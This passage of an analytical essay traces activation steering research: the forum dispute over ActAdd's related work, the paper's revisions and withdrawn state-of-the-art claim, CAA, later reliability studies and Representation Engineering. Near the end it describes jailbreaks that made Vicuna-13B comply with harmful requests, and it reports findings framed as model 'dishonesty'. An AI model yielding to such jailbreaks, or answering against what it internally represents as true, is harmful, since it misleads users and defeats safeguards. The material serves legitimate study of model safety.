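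Dan H was mistaken about the number of works cited. A formatting break made the related-work section seem to end after two papers, but it continued with Mikolov, Larsen, White and others. Dan H accepted the correction, and Turner later put the total at 14 works, some of them in footnotes. Dan H's complaint about the placement had some merit. Turner explained that he had moved some of the related work from the body of an earlier draft into footnotes so that readers would reach the results sooner. In response to the complaint, he collected the material in an appendix and wrote a paragraph about task arithmetic.

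Oliver Habryka, a site moderator whom the post thanks for feedback, defended it. He counted about ten related works and called Dan H's bar arbitrary. He thought a link in a footnote was fine and that readers could add missing work in the comments. Dan H answered that a related-work section puts the comparisons in one place so that a busy reader can quickly see what is new, and that peer reviewers penalise papers that mention closely related work without explaining how they differ from it. He also said that he had seen a good number of papers on this kind of steering in the past year, while many forum readers would be new to the idea and would think the post more novel than it was.

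Thomas Kwa's comment at the top of the same page was evidence for that last worry. He called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. Dan H quoted this and asked what it meant if academics without any special concern about AI catastrophe had published a similar idea months earlier, and whether people on the forum noticed progress only when somebody posted it there. When another commenter brought up the task arithmetic paper, Kwa said he was very impressed by it too, though he still preferred working with activations and was quite uncertain about it. Within the month he revised his first comment, ranking reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models, above the post for what it can get systems to do.

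Habryka then compared the post with a paper Dan H had co-authored, whose related-work section he described as basically a list with perhaps half a sentence on each entry. Dan H replied that he mostly worked in areas with little closely related work, and that his papers discussed such work at length when it existed. One of them spent about half its pages on comparisons with the two nearest methods. If the main difference here was between activations and weights, he wanted a more careful conceptual comparison or, better, experiments.

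Dan H's standard is reasonable, but it depends on which prior work is closest. The post treated the work of Subramani and colleagues as closest and explained over several paragraphs how its own approach differed. Judged by that choice, the post met the conceptual half of the standard. It did not meet the experimental half for any prior work, because it has no experiment comparing its vectors with optimized vectors or task vectors.

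### Who was first, and by what clock?

Another commenter argued that the two methods were "really different" because deriving a task vector takes many backward passes over a lot of data, while an activation vector takes a forward pass on a tiny amount of data and so achieves its effect with far less compute. The commenter added that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion had been adding and subtracting weight differences since October 2022, two months before the task arithmetic paper.

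Dan H accepted that the new method was efficient but asked whether it sacrificed performance. Nobody could say, and the other commenter agreed that a reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic text.

He also said that because papers take months to write, it is often unclear who had an idea first, so the usual convention is to go by when a standard-sized paper first appeared on arXiv. He warned that without this convention there would be an arms race, with "everyone spamming snippets before doing careful, extensive science". Dan H raised the same fear of a race to the bottom in 2024, when discussing the refusal post.

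The rule makes little difference in the case he was discussing. Task arithmetic came out before the GPT-2 post however the two are dated, and the only open question was whether they were the same idea, which can't be settled by comparing dates. The rule would matter for *Inference-Time Intervention*, which came before the group's own work only if forum posts do not count.

The worry about incentives is better founded. If a short note can claim an idea, researchers have a reason to post early and often, and the people who do the slower work lose out. But the GPT-2 post is a poor example of a short note. It included code, failures, controls and measurements, and was longer than most conference papers. A rule that gave it no weight would push researchers to withhold such work until it was formatted correctly, which would not make the science more careful.

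Someone else in the thread suggested treating a forum post as a journal submission. On that view, a comment pointing out a missed paper is the review process working as intended. The comparison fits fairly well, except that a reviewer can hold up publication until the authors respond, whereas people had already read and praised the post by the time Dan H commented.

### The second critic

The user jsteinhardt said that he too found the post hard to engage with, because he could not tell whether it was basically the same as the task arithmetic paper. He was assuming it was. He thought the new paragraph had not helped, and he criticized the moderators for picking at Dan H's wording when, he thought, other people with the expertise to make the same point had stopped bothering to.

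Turner answered that the work was very different, and offered a clearer paragraph stating explicitly that his method does not change the weights. He also said that he had written the related-work section with an earlier complaint of jsteinhardt's in mind. jsteinhardt had complained that most LessWrong posts do not cite previous work, so a reader who recognises an idea cannot tell whether the writer has something new to add, is explaining it better, or has unknowingly reinvented it. jsteinhardt said he normally stopped reading at that point.

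jsteinhardt's second reply, which he said took about an hour, is the most substantial criticism in the thread. He called the write-up more thorough than nearly everything else on the site, agreed that it cited work in almost every relevant branch, and thought Dan H had concentrated too much on one paper. But he saw all of these works as variations on one idea, which is to change a model's activations or weights to control what it does when it runs. In his view, Turner's group had adapted "some well-explored ideas" to a use they cared about, and a phrase such as "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead readers, apparently including Kwa.

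Two of his supporting arguments deserve a closer look. He wrote that simple averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. For probes, this is close to exact. Take the toy activations from earlier, with harmful instructions averaging (5, 6) and harmless ones averaging (2, 2), and train a standard probe (logistic regression) whose weights start at zero. At the start it gives every example a probability of one half, so the first step is

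$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x_i = \frac{\eta}{4}\left(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\right) = \frac{\eta}{4}(3, 4)$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is an activation, $y_i$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $\mu$ is a group's average. The probe's first move is exactly along the difference in means. This makes the gap between Turner's method and Nanda's probes, or those in *Inference-Time Intervention*, look small.

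This does not apply to the method of Subramani and colleagues. They compute the gradient from how well the model writes a chosen sentence, after the vector has passed through the model's later layers, so the first step has no particular reason to match a difference between two prompts. Theirs was also the method that mattered most for the post's comparison, and treating the two methods as the same idea leaves out the post's argument that a vector found by subtraction is better evidence about the model.

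He also wrote that an idea which works on activations usually works on weights. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position does have the same effect as changing one of the model's weights, the constant term (bias) that the previous layer adds to its output. The GPT-2 post added its vectors only at the first few positions, so the match is not exact there. Task arithmetic changes all the weights, and its effect on the activations varies with the input, so the two methods overlap only in a small part of what each does.

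Turner thanked jsteinhardt and said that the comment would probably improve both the post and the upcoming paper. He mostly edited the post's layout, removing the misleading break, moving the footnotes into the appendix and adding subheadings. The clearer sentence about leaving the weights unchanged was not added to the appendix, and the post kept its "new way of interacting with LLMs" heading and the "brand new" line in its conclusion. The paper changed more. There, Turner and colleagues credit Subramani and Hernandez with pioneering activation engineering, the approach the post had named. A table, with task arithmetic in the first row, sorts earlier work by whether it changes weights or activations and by how it finds its vectors, which is close to how jsteinhardt had laid it out in his comment.

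## How did the GPT-2 post become a paper and lead to Contrastive Activation Addition?

Turner's group released a paper version of the GPT-2 post in August 2023, three months after the post, as *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*. The new title included the post's main claim of novelty. Gavin Leech, who had not contributed to the post, joined as technical writer. On his web page about the paper, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), Leech says he contributed 190 hours of work. His summary of the abstract calls ActAdd the "first? alignment method" that needs no training data or gradient descent (the question mark is his). In its own announcement, the group said only that the method was unusual in this respect.

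They kept rewriting the paper for more than a year. By October 2024 it had a new title and was in its fifth version on arXiv. The group also prepared another text for ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. Leech's page lists the work as a preprint.

| | August 2023 | October 2024 | Text for ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* | *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* | Same as October 2024 |
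| New authors | Gavin Leech | Juan J. Vazquez | None |
| Main models | GPT-2-XL | GPT-2-XL, OPT, Llama 3 | GPT-2-XL, Llama 3.1 |
| Main tests | Wedding text, factual recall, speed | Adds toxicity and sentiment | Adds a second toxicity dataset and newer rival methods |
| Claim | Broad control without harm to unrelated text | State of the art on toxicity and on turning negative text positive | Substantial control, but not state of the art |

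OPT is a family of open models that Meta released before Llama. Other versions of the paper used GPT-J and a first-generation Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

### More systematic tests of the wedding vector

In the post, the group tested the wedding vector on two short summaries by GPT-4. For the paper, they used OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web pages OpenAI collected to train GPT-2. They sampled 300,000 documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". They measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted the sentences with and without the vector, which they added before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1.

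The result is a ratio of perplexities:

$\text{ratio} = e^{-X}$

Here $X$ is the average amount by which steering raises the log-probability of each token. In documents with no wedding words, the ratio was about 1. Where 3% of the words were about weddings, it was about 0.96, so $X$ was about 0.04 and the steered model gave each actual token roughly 4% more probability. The post reported a ratio of 0.875 with the same layer and coefficient, but on sentences that were entirely about weddings. One would expect a smaller effect on web pages that are mostly about something else.

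Perplexity could also fall for reasons unrelated to weddings, so Turner and colleagues recorded the change in probability for about 500,000 tokens from 500 documents. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings. Those whose probability fell most had no obvious theme, and the falls were much smaller.

They also counted wedding words in the model's completions. GPT-2-XL generated 200 completions of 40 tokens from the opening "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer at which they added the vector. Layer 6 worked best, with more than 90% of completions mentioning weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

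The 90% figure and the evidence that steering does little harm come from different layers, so combining them would overrate the method. In the post, adding the wedding vector before layer 9 or an earlier layer made the model worse at predicting sentences about shipping. The vector was therefore most effective at a layer where it also did damage. The perplexity results come from layer 16, by which point the vector's effect on the number of wedding words had declined from its peak.

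Weddings may also have been a favourable topic. The group later tried single-word vectors for a range of topics with a coefficient of 2, and had GPT-3.5 judge 100 completions for each. Steering raised the share of completions on the topic by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", where it did not work. In the ICLR text, with 1,000 completions per topic and a newer model as judge, steering worked for every topic and the range was 5 to 25 points. These gains are far below the 90% from the wedding test, though the results are not directly comparable because the scoring method and coefficient differed.

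To test general knowledge, the group used 29,774 fill-in sentences from ConceptNet, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the answer is "water". The right answer was among the model's most probable next tokens almost equally often with and without the wedding vector. This is good evidence that a weak vector does not affect factual recall, but it does not cover the stronger vectors in the post's best-known examples, such as "Love" minus "Hate" at a coefficient of 5.

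The remaining test in the first version measured speed. Computing and adding a vector slows the model down, but the percentage slowdown shrank as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

### A new argument for steering

By 2024 the group had also added an argument for why anyone should steer a model when prompting is easier. It runs as follows:

1. Some prompts make a model do much better on a task without giving it any new information about the task. Asking it to think "step-by-step" is one example.
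2. The model therefore has abilities that an ordinary prompt does not bring out. The group calls this an "elicitation overhang".
3. There may be abilities that no prompt brings out. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may have the internal machinery for eloquence and for mathematics, but if it models its training text accurately, it will treat eloquent mathematical prose as very improbable.
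4. A researcher who works on activations could perhaps switch on both sets of machinery at once.

The third step is the weakest because it concerns a model that only imitates its training text, whereas a chat model trained to follow instructions can often combine two styles when asked. The group's experiments cover topics, toxicity and sentiment. They do not test the argument, because none involves an ability that prompts had failed to bring out. Turner and colleagues say they have not examined the effect on reasoning.

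They also noted that a steering vector takes up no room in the model's limited context window. But it needs tuning and access to the model's activations, which companies that sell use of their models over the internet usually do not provide.

### A claim of state of the art, and its withdrawal

In the October 2024 abstract, Turner and colleagues wrote that ActAdd achieved "SOTA" (state of the art) on reducing toxicity and on shifting text from negative to positive sentiment, a stronger claim than any in the post.

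The toxicity test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead models into offensive language. The Perspective API, an automated scoring service, rated the toxicity of each continuation. The OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0.134 without steering and 0.112 with ActAdd. The closest competing method on that model, PREADD, scored 0.122, and its text was far less fluent. PREADD contrasts the model's predictions under different prompts and uses the difference to adjust which words the model chooses. The group reused the published figures for PREADD. On Llama 3, ActAdd lowered toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108.

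In the sentiment test, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. ActAdd on Llama 3 turned negative reviews positive 66.9% of the time, the best figure in the table. The best PREADD figure, 62.4%, came from OPT, where ActAdd reached only 56.4%. The table has no PREADD result for Llama 3, so comparing the two best figures means comparing different models as well as different methods. On OPT, ActAdd's text was more fluent, with a perplexity of about 21 compared with 67 for PREADD's.

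When changing positive text to negative, PREADD succeeded 63.1% of the time and ActAdd on OPT 43.2%. The group pointed out that PREADD's higher success rate came with poor fluency. They did not discuss FUDGE, a method that uses a classifier to reweight the model's next words, which reached 53.2% with almost the same fluency as ActAdd. They may have left it out because they were comparing methods on one model and FUDGE ran on a different one in their toxicity test. By that standard, though, they should also drop the record they claimed for changing negative text to positive.

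For the ICLR version, Turner and colleagues reran the comparisons on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of 3. They compared against more methods, including Language Model Arithmetic (LMA), which combines the predictions of several models. They also added /pol/, a dataset named after a 4chan message board known for abusive posts. The table shows some of their results, with lower scores being better for both toxicity and disfluency, which is the perplexity of the generated text.

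| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Disfluency, /pol/ | Negative reviews turned positive | Disfluency, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 19.3 | 20.0% | 18.5 |
| Prompting | not tested | not tested | not tested | 24.6% | 18.4 |
| ActAdd | 0.101 | 0.305 | 48.0 | 34.9% | 29.3 |
| PREADD | 0.099 | 0.234 | 19.3 | 33.9% | 19.1 |
| LMA with a classifier | 0.090 | 0.205 | 18.7 | 45.9% | 17.5 |

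ActAdd reduced toxicity by 20% on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29% for the best method. On /pol/, it reduced toxicity by 6%, compared with 37% for the best method, and its text was more than twice as disfluent as the unsteered model's. ActAdd was better than a prompt at changing the sentiment of reviews, but its text was again less fluent.

The group revised the abstract to say that ActAdd "does not achieve SOTA". They explained that the method had seemed the best at first, but stronger methods had since come out and the /pol/ results showed it did not reliably win across datasets. That explains the result for LMA but not for PREADD, which ActAdd had beaten on toxicity in October. In the new test, PREADD was level with ActAdd on RealToxicityPrompts and well ahead on /pol/, with better fluency on both. So the October result depended partly on the model and test used.

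### How the paper's account of earlier work changed

The paper, under its first title, credited others with pioneering activation engineering. In the October 2024 version, Turner and colleagues listed as one of their contributions that they "unify past literature on related topics to introduce *activation engineering*". But they also cited *Plug and Play Language Models* in the sentence that defines the approach, so only the name and the grouping of earlier work could be new.

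They were more exact about ActAdd itself. Their table of earlier work has a weights column, an activations column and three rows:

- **From differences after fine-tuning.** Task arithmetic is here, in the weights column.
- **From a gradient-based search for each query.** In the activations column, this row holds Dathathri, Subramani and Hernandez.
- **From differences between prompt pairs.** In the activations column, this row holds ActAdd and *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li and colleagues.

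By October 2024, ActAdd shared the one category on the chart that it might have had to itself. The text also groups it with the method of Li and colleagues, as the two that compute a vector directly instead of searching for one. Turner had earlier stressed that Li's method needed some prior optimization. The group still pointed out that ActAdd needed fewer examples, and that Li and colleagues applied their vector at every token position while ActAdd used only some. Turner's group also said that representation engineering had followed their own work.

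The claims to novelty also became more modest. The post called the method "brand new", while a 2024 version of the paper calls it "a novel way to interact with LLMs" and presents it as a complement to existing methods. The conclusion of the ICLR text describes it as "lightweight and sometimes effective".

Turner's group thanked an anonymous ICML reviewer for "extremely thoughtful comments", which suggests that the paper had been reviewed for that conference. They credited Leech with writing the main text from the original post, formalizing the algorithm and reviewing the literature. They credited Vazquez with writing part of the text and running experiments on Llama 3, OPT and GPT-2.

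### From one pair of prompts to many

While the ActAdd paper was going through these versions, Nina Rimsky took the idea further in 2023 forum posts on steering sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. This work led to the Contrastive Activation Addition preprint, which she wrote with Nick Gabrieli, Julian Schulz, Meg Tong, Evan Hubinger and Turner. Of the six, only Turner had also worked on the GPT-2 post, although his group thanked Schulz for comments on a draft of the ActAdd paper. The new method's name contains "Activation Addition", so citing it by name also refers to the older method.

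Rimsky and colleagues replaced the pair of prompts with a set of paired examples of one behaviour, such as factual and hallucinatory answers. For a given layer $L$, the vector is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

$v_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_L(x_i^{+}) - a_L(x_i^{-})\right)$

Here $a_L(x_i^{+})$ is the residual-stream activation for the example that shows the behaviour, and $a_L(x_i^{-})$ is the activation for the example that shows the opposite behaviour. As the model answers, the researcher adds a multiple of $v_L$ at every token position after the user's prompt.

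With a single pair, the formula gives roughly the vector of the GPT-2 post. The change in where the researcher adds it matters more than it may seem. ActAdd changes only the first few positions, so its influence on later words depends on attention carrying it forward, while CAA adds the same vector directly at every new token.

The ActAdd paper distinguished its method from Li and colleagues' *Inference-Time Intervention* by the number of examples used and the positions where the vector is added. CAA is closer to *Inference-Time Intervention* on both points, because it averages over many examples and adds the vector throughout the answer. Like ActAdd, however, it uses the residual stream, whereas Li and colleagues selected individual attention heads. Describing CAA simply as the successor to the GPT-2 post therefore gives Li and colleagues too little credit.

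The choice of model also made the work more relevant to safety. GPT-2-XL only continues text, while Llama 2 Chat is Meta's conversational model, trained to follow instructions and decline some requests. Rimsky and colleagues tested the vectors with multiple-choice questions about behaviour and with open-ended questions. The open-ended questions matter because a vector might change which of two options a model picks without changing what it writes when there are no options. They reported that the vectors changed behaviour significantly, worked on top of fine-tuning and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and reduced capabilities only minimally. Their comparison with prompting was much more demanding than the one in the GPT-2 post, which used only the word "weddings" as the prompt.

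The peer-reviewed version of the CAA paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in August 2024, along with a second award in the area of ethics, bias and fairness. The version of the ActAdd paper that claimed state-of-the-art results came out two months later. Neither set of ActAdd results includes a comparison with CAA, so those experiments don't show how much averaging over pairs would have helped.

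### What averaging removes

A simple model of the activations shows what to expect from more pairs. Suppose the difference for pair $i$ is

$\delta_i = d + b + e_i$

where $d$ is the part that corresponds to the behaviour, $b$ is anything else that differs in the same way in every pair, and $e_i$ is whatever happens to differ in that pair alone. If the accidental parts are independent and have typical length $s$, their average over $n$ pairs has a typical length of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. Four pairs halve it and 80 pairs reduce it to about a ninth. Going on to 320 pairs, four times the work, only takes it to about an eighteenth.

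Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that the benefit of adding examples began to level off at around 80. That fits the calculation, although the exact number must depend on the behaviour and the model.

Adding more pairs does not reduce $b$. White's smile vector had this problem, and CAA could have it too if, for example, every factual answer in a dataset were shorter than its hallucinated counterpart. The vector would then partly encode shortness, and a researcher who tested it on the same kind of data might not notice.

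The model also gives a way to predict whether a vector will work. Leave out $b$ for a moment. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so the typical cosine similarity between two pairs' differences is

$\cos(\delta_i, \delta_j) \approx \frac{|d|^2}{|d|^2 + s^2}$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the behaviour part has length 3 and the accidental part has length 4, the similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. If the accidental part has length 1, the similarity is 0.9. A high value means that the model represents the behaviour similarly across pairs.

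Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found this pattern in practice. Vectors steered better when the differences in their training pairs had higher cosine similarity and the activations for positive and negative examples were better separated. Researchers can measure both properties before steering.

### How the method did in later tests

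Braun and colleagues also compared seven types of prompt for making the vectors. On average, every type moved the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly the best. But the effect varied a great deal between inputs and was often the opposite of what they intended. An average can hide this. If a vector's effects followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the vector would work on average but push the model the wrong way on about 31% of inputs.

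They also found that the vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions. Turner's group said that vectors found by subtraction matter because they are evidence about how the model represents a concept. In the 2024 paper, it argued that the direction for something like love versus hate stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs. If seven ways of asking for one behaviour give seven different directions, it is less clear that the model has a single direction for it.

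The finding does not refute the idea, though, because each prompt type could add its own unwanted part $b$ to the same $d$. If each $b$ has length 4, $d$ has length 3, and all are perpendicular, two such vectors would have a cosine similarity of only 0.36. Each vector would also shift the model's activations more along $b$ than along $d$, which might be why the effects vary so much. Braun and colleagues concluded that steering is unreliable when a behaviour does not correspond to a coherent direction, and left open that some behaviours do.

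Hao and colleagues reported that contrastive steering is reliable only on inputs similar to those used to make the vector. Adversarial inputs could reverse the steered behaviour, which is a problem for using steering as a safeguard. The vectors also worsened the model's overall perplexity, though less so in larger models. Rimsky and colleagues could still be right that steering does minimal harm to capabilities, because a model can get worse at predicting text in general but lose little on a test of knowledge, and the harm depends heavily on the coefficient.

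The forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* argues that researchers tend to test a new method on datasets made for it, where it does well, and often leave out the datasets used in earlier work. The post draws on a study by Tan and colleagues, accepted at NeurIPS 2024, which found substantial limits to the robustness and reliability of CAA. The ActAdd paper fits this criticism, since its lead disappeared when its authors added a dataset and ran the rival methods on one model.

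*Steering off Course* (2025) made the most sweeping criticism of steering methods. It was published at ACL, a year after CAA won a prize there. The paper compared steering methods across many models. Many showed no improvement, and some got worse. It concludes that the assumptions behind the methods have fundamental flaws. That may be too strong for every use of steering, but it is a fair warning against generalizing from GPT-2-XL or Llama 2 Chat to other models.

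Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, objected that existing methods use one fixed vector whatever the input means, and proposed a method that adapts the vector to the input. The toy example from the start shows the problem with a fixed vector. Adding (3, 4) raises every activation's projection by 5, which moves a harmless instruction from 1.4 to 6.4, within the harmful range, but moves a harmful one from 9.4 to 14.4, beyond anything the model normally produces. Their objection is slightly overstated, because removing a refusal direction already takes a different amount from each activation.

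*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo et al., 2025) builds the steering vector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Soo and colleagues selected the features they wanted with optimization techniques, although the GPT-2 post had presented avoiding optimization as an advantage. On two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the resulting vectors steered better than those of CAA, the best-known descendant of the post's method, and kept the text coherent. Stronger steering still somewhat reduced the model's general ability with every method they tested, which is the oldest problem with steering.

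## What did representation engineering share with the GPT-2 post, and how did it credit it?

Two months before the CAA paper came out, a group that shared no members with Turner's team published a much longer paper on the same kind of vector. Most of its authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or at American universities. The last author listed is Dan Hendrycks, the Dan H who had complained in May about the post's related work.

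*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) studied what goes on inside models by looking at patterns of activation spread over many neurons. Many other researchers were using mechanistic interpretability, which traces how individual neurons and their connections carry out a computation. The paper compared the choice between these approaches to a split between two schools of neuroscience. The GPT-2 post had no such theory behind it, but in practice both groups relied on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, which a researcher can find by comparing contrasting inputs.

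### Reading a concept

Zou's group divided the work into reading, which means locating a concept in the activations, and control, which means changing it. They named their reading method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), after brain scanning. It has three steps:

1. Put many texts into a template that asks about the concept, such as "Consider the happiness in the following scenario". For a process such as lying, tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person.
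2. Record the activation at the last token, just before the model answers. For a process, record it at every token of the response.
3. Pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the line along which a set of points varies most, and this line gives the "reading vector".

Representation engineering subtracts paired activations, as ActAdd does, and neither method uses gradient descent. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough for representation engineering. It uses PCA where CAA later used a plain average, and the two can give nearly the same result.

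The toy instructions from earlier, paired in the order listed, have the differences (3, 4), (3, 3) and (3, 5). PCA normally subtracts the average first, which leaves (0, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), so it would return the direction (0, 1), which is only the accidental variation between pairs. Zou's group reversed the sign of every other difference when extracting a process, presumably to avoid this. With the middle difference reversed, PCA gives about (0.62, 0.78), close to the difference-in-means direction of (0.6, 0.8).

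For concepts, they often paired texts at random, so the order of subtraction was also random. This let them find the direction without labels, though they still used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and the direction's sign. With so few examples, PCA occasionally picked up a superficial feature of the texts, and that run did much worse.

A researcher can then use the vector as a detector, by projecting new activations onto it. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 Chat picked the true answer about 32% of the time, averaged over three model sizes. Choosing the answer with the highest reading for truthfulness raised this to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to make the vector. Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often represent the truth internally but give a different answer, which they call dishonesty. The gap between the two scores is large, but "dishonesty" is a strong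 word for it. In the GPT-2 post, Turner's group used its vectors only to change what the model wrote.

### Three ways of control

The simplest way to control the model is to add the reading vector to its activations, much as in ActAdd. Zou's group pointed out the drawback that the vector pushes in the same direction whatever the input. Wang, Yang and Peng made the same objection to existing steering methods in 2025.

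Their second method, the contrast vector, avoids this by computing a new vector for every input. They run the model on the user's question twice, with opposite instructions such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract one set of activations from the other to get the vector. They add it at several layers, from earliest to latest, and recompute it at each one because a change at one layer alters what the later layers receive.

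All this makes the model slower, so their third method, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), does the work in advance by fine-tuning. It adds small matrices to the model's attention weights and trains them until the activations match a target:

$r_{\text{target}} = r + \alpha\, v_{\text{contrast}} + \beta\, v_{\text{reading}}$

Here $r$ is the original model's activation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how far to move it along each vector. In the honesty experiment $\alpha$ was 5 and $\beta$ was 0, so the activation moved only along the contrast vector.

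| | ActAdd | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | One pair of short prompts | Many pairs of texts | The user's input under two instructions | Training inputs under two instructions |
| What it does with the differences | Adds them directly | Runs PCA, then adds the result | Adds them directly | Uses them as a training target |
| Same vector for every input | Yes | Yes | No | No vector when running |
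| Gradient descent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changes the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

LoRRA differs most from the GPT-2 post because it relies on optimization. The contrast vector is in some ways closer to ActAdd than the reading vector is, since it requires only a pair of prompts and a subtraction.

Besides adding or subtracting a vector, Zou's group also described adding it conditionally and projecting it out of the activations. Arditi and colleagues later used the same projection formula for ablation.

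### ActAdd as a baseline

Zou and colleagues compared their methods with ActAdd on the version of TruthfulQA in which the model must choose one correct answer. The figures are the percentages of questions that two sizes of Llama 2 Chat answered correctly.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd, modified | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
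| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The ActAdd row reports a variant that takes the difference between two prompts' activations at the last token. Zou's group wrote that this variant did better than the original, so they compared their method with the stronger version, but they didn't report a score for the original.

Their reading vector beat ActAdd by 0.4 points on the smaller model, or about three more correct answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The 3.6-point lead on the larger model is more convincing, though the table has no margins of error. The large gains came from the contrast vector, which took more than three times as much computation, and from LoRRA, which added almost none after training. Computing a vector for each input therefore seems to have helped much more than replacing one pair of prompts with PCA over many.

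The table leaves out *Inference-Time Intervention*, although Li and colleagues had developed their method on TruthfulQA and Zou's group cites the paper. Li's main result came from scoring answers the model wrote itself, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table. A fair comparison would have required running the method again.

Zou's group tested five methods on Llama 2 Chat to find out which kind of vector best captures "utility", or how pleasant a situation is. One method, Prompt Difference, takes the difference between the activations of a word and its antonym, and they used "Love" and "Hate". This is very close to the GPT-2 post's best-known vector, but the appendix describes the method without a citation.

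Representation Engineering tested whether each vector could classify scenarios, whether adding it changed the sentiment of the model's text, and whether removing it made the model worse at judging scenarios. Prompt Difference did well on the first two tests, but removing it had no noticeable effect. Logistic regression classified scenarios best but barely changed the model's behaviour. This complicates jsteinhardt's argument that averaging is roughly one step of gradient descent, because even if the first step is the same, a fully trained probe can end up with a direction that is much less useful for steering. The difference in means, which Arditi and colleagues later used for refusal, did best overall.

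### What the paper cites

Zou and colleagues cite both the GPT-2 post and its preprint. In their related-work section, they describe ActAdd as the "culmination of a series of blog posts" and cite four posts by Turner's group, three on the maze-solving network and the one on GPT-2-XL. They explain that ActAdd uses differences between activations to capture a concept. After a few more examples by other groups, they write that they are "building on this line of work" with improved methods.

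The posts appear in the reference list as articles, with "AI Alignment Forum" in place of a journal name. The list also includes three 2023 forum posts by Nina Rimsky. Zou's group evidently considered forum posts formal enough to cite. Dan H had argued that priority should depend on when a paper reached arXiv, but one can credit a post without using its date to decide who was first.

The paper's conceptual comparison with ActAdd is one sentence in the related-work section, which is thin by the standard Dan H set in May. Its experimental comparison is better than any the GPT-2 post made with the work closest to its own, because the main honesty table includes a row for ActAdd.

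The coverage of other steering work is patchier. The latest revision does not cite task arithmetic, which Dan H's complaint had begun with, *Plug and Play Language Models*, or the work of Subramani and colleagues, which is the most similar to the post. The related-work section covers a great deal of other research, and these omissions don't show bad faith. But they suggest that a missing reference is weak evidence of carelessness or of an attempt to look original, since a critic who cared about citation missed some too.

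In the ActAdd paper, Turner's group cited Zou's group in return, crediting them with a range of ways to derive steering vectors and edit activations, some of which use optimization. Turner's group distinguished their own work by noting that they steered different models on different tasks, which explains little about how the methods differ. The October 2024 toxicity comparison includes none of Zou's methods, although Zou's group tested Turner's.

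### Section 6.2: harmfulness in Vicuna-13B

Section 6.2 of the paper matters for a later dispute about who deserved credit for the refusal result. In it, Zou's group studied Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama, to learn why jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. It could work by preventing the model from detecting that the request is harmful, or the model could detect the harm and comply anyway.

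Representation Engineering took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a dataset for testing jailbreaks, and 64 ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. It paired harmful with harmless instructions, subtracted the activations within each pair, and ran PCA on the differences. The resulting vector classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with more than 90% accuracy.

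They then added two jailbreaks, an instruction to start the answer with "Sure here's" and a string of near-nonsense found by an automated search. Vicuna now complied with many harmful instructions, and with most of them when the nonsense string was present, but the vector's accuracy stayed above 90%. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness that persists under jailbreaks, so something else must explain why it complies.

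Next they tried to use the vector to make Vicuna refuse more reliably. Adding it to every activation risks making all instructions look harmful, so they also tried a conditional version, the piece-wise operation:

$R' = R + \text{sign}(R^{\top}v)\,v$

The formula pushes the activation $R$ further along $v$ if it already points that way, and in the opposite direction otherwise. As printed, this separates harmful from harmless instructions only if zero falls between their projections. In the toy example, the projections range from 1.4 for a harmless instruction to 9.4 for a harmful one, so the formula would push all of them up. If projections are measured from the cut-off of 5, a harmless projection of 1.4 becomes −3.6, and a push of 5 takes it down to −8.6, while a harmful projection of 6.4 becomes 1.4 and moves up to 6.4. Adding the vector to every activation would raise the harmless instruction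 from −3.6 to 1.4, on the harmful side of the cut-off.

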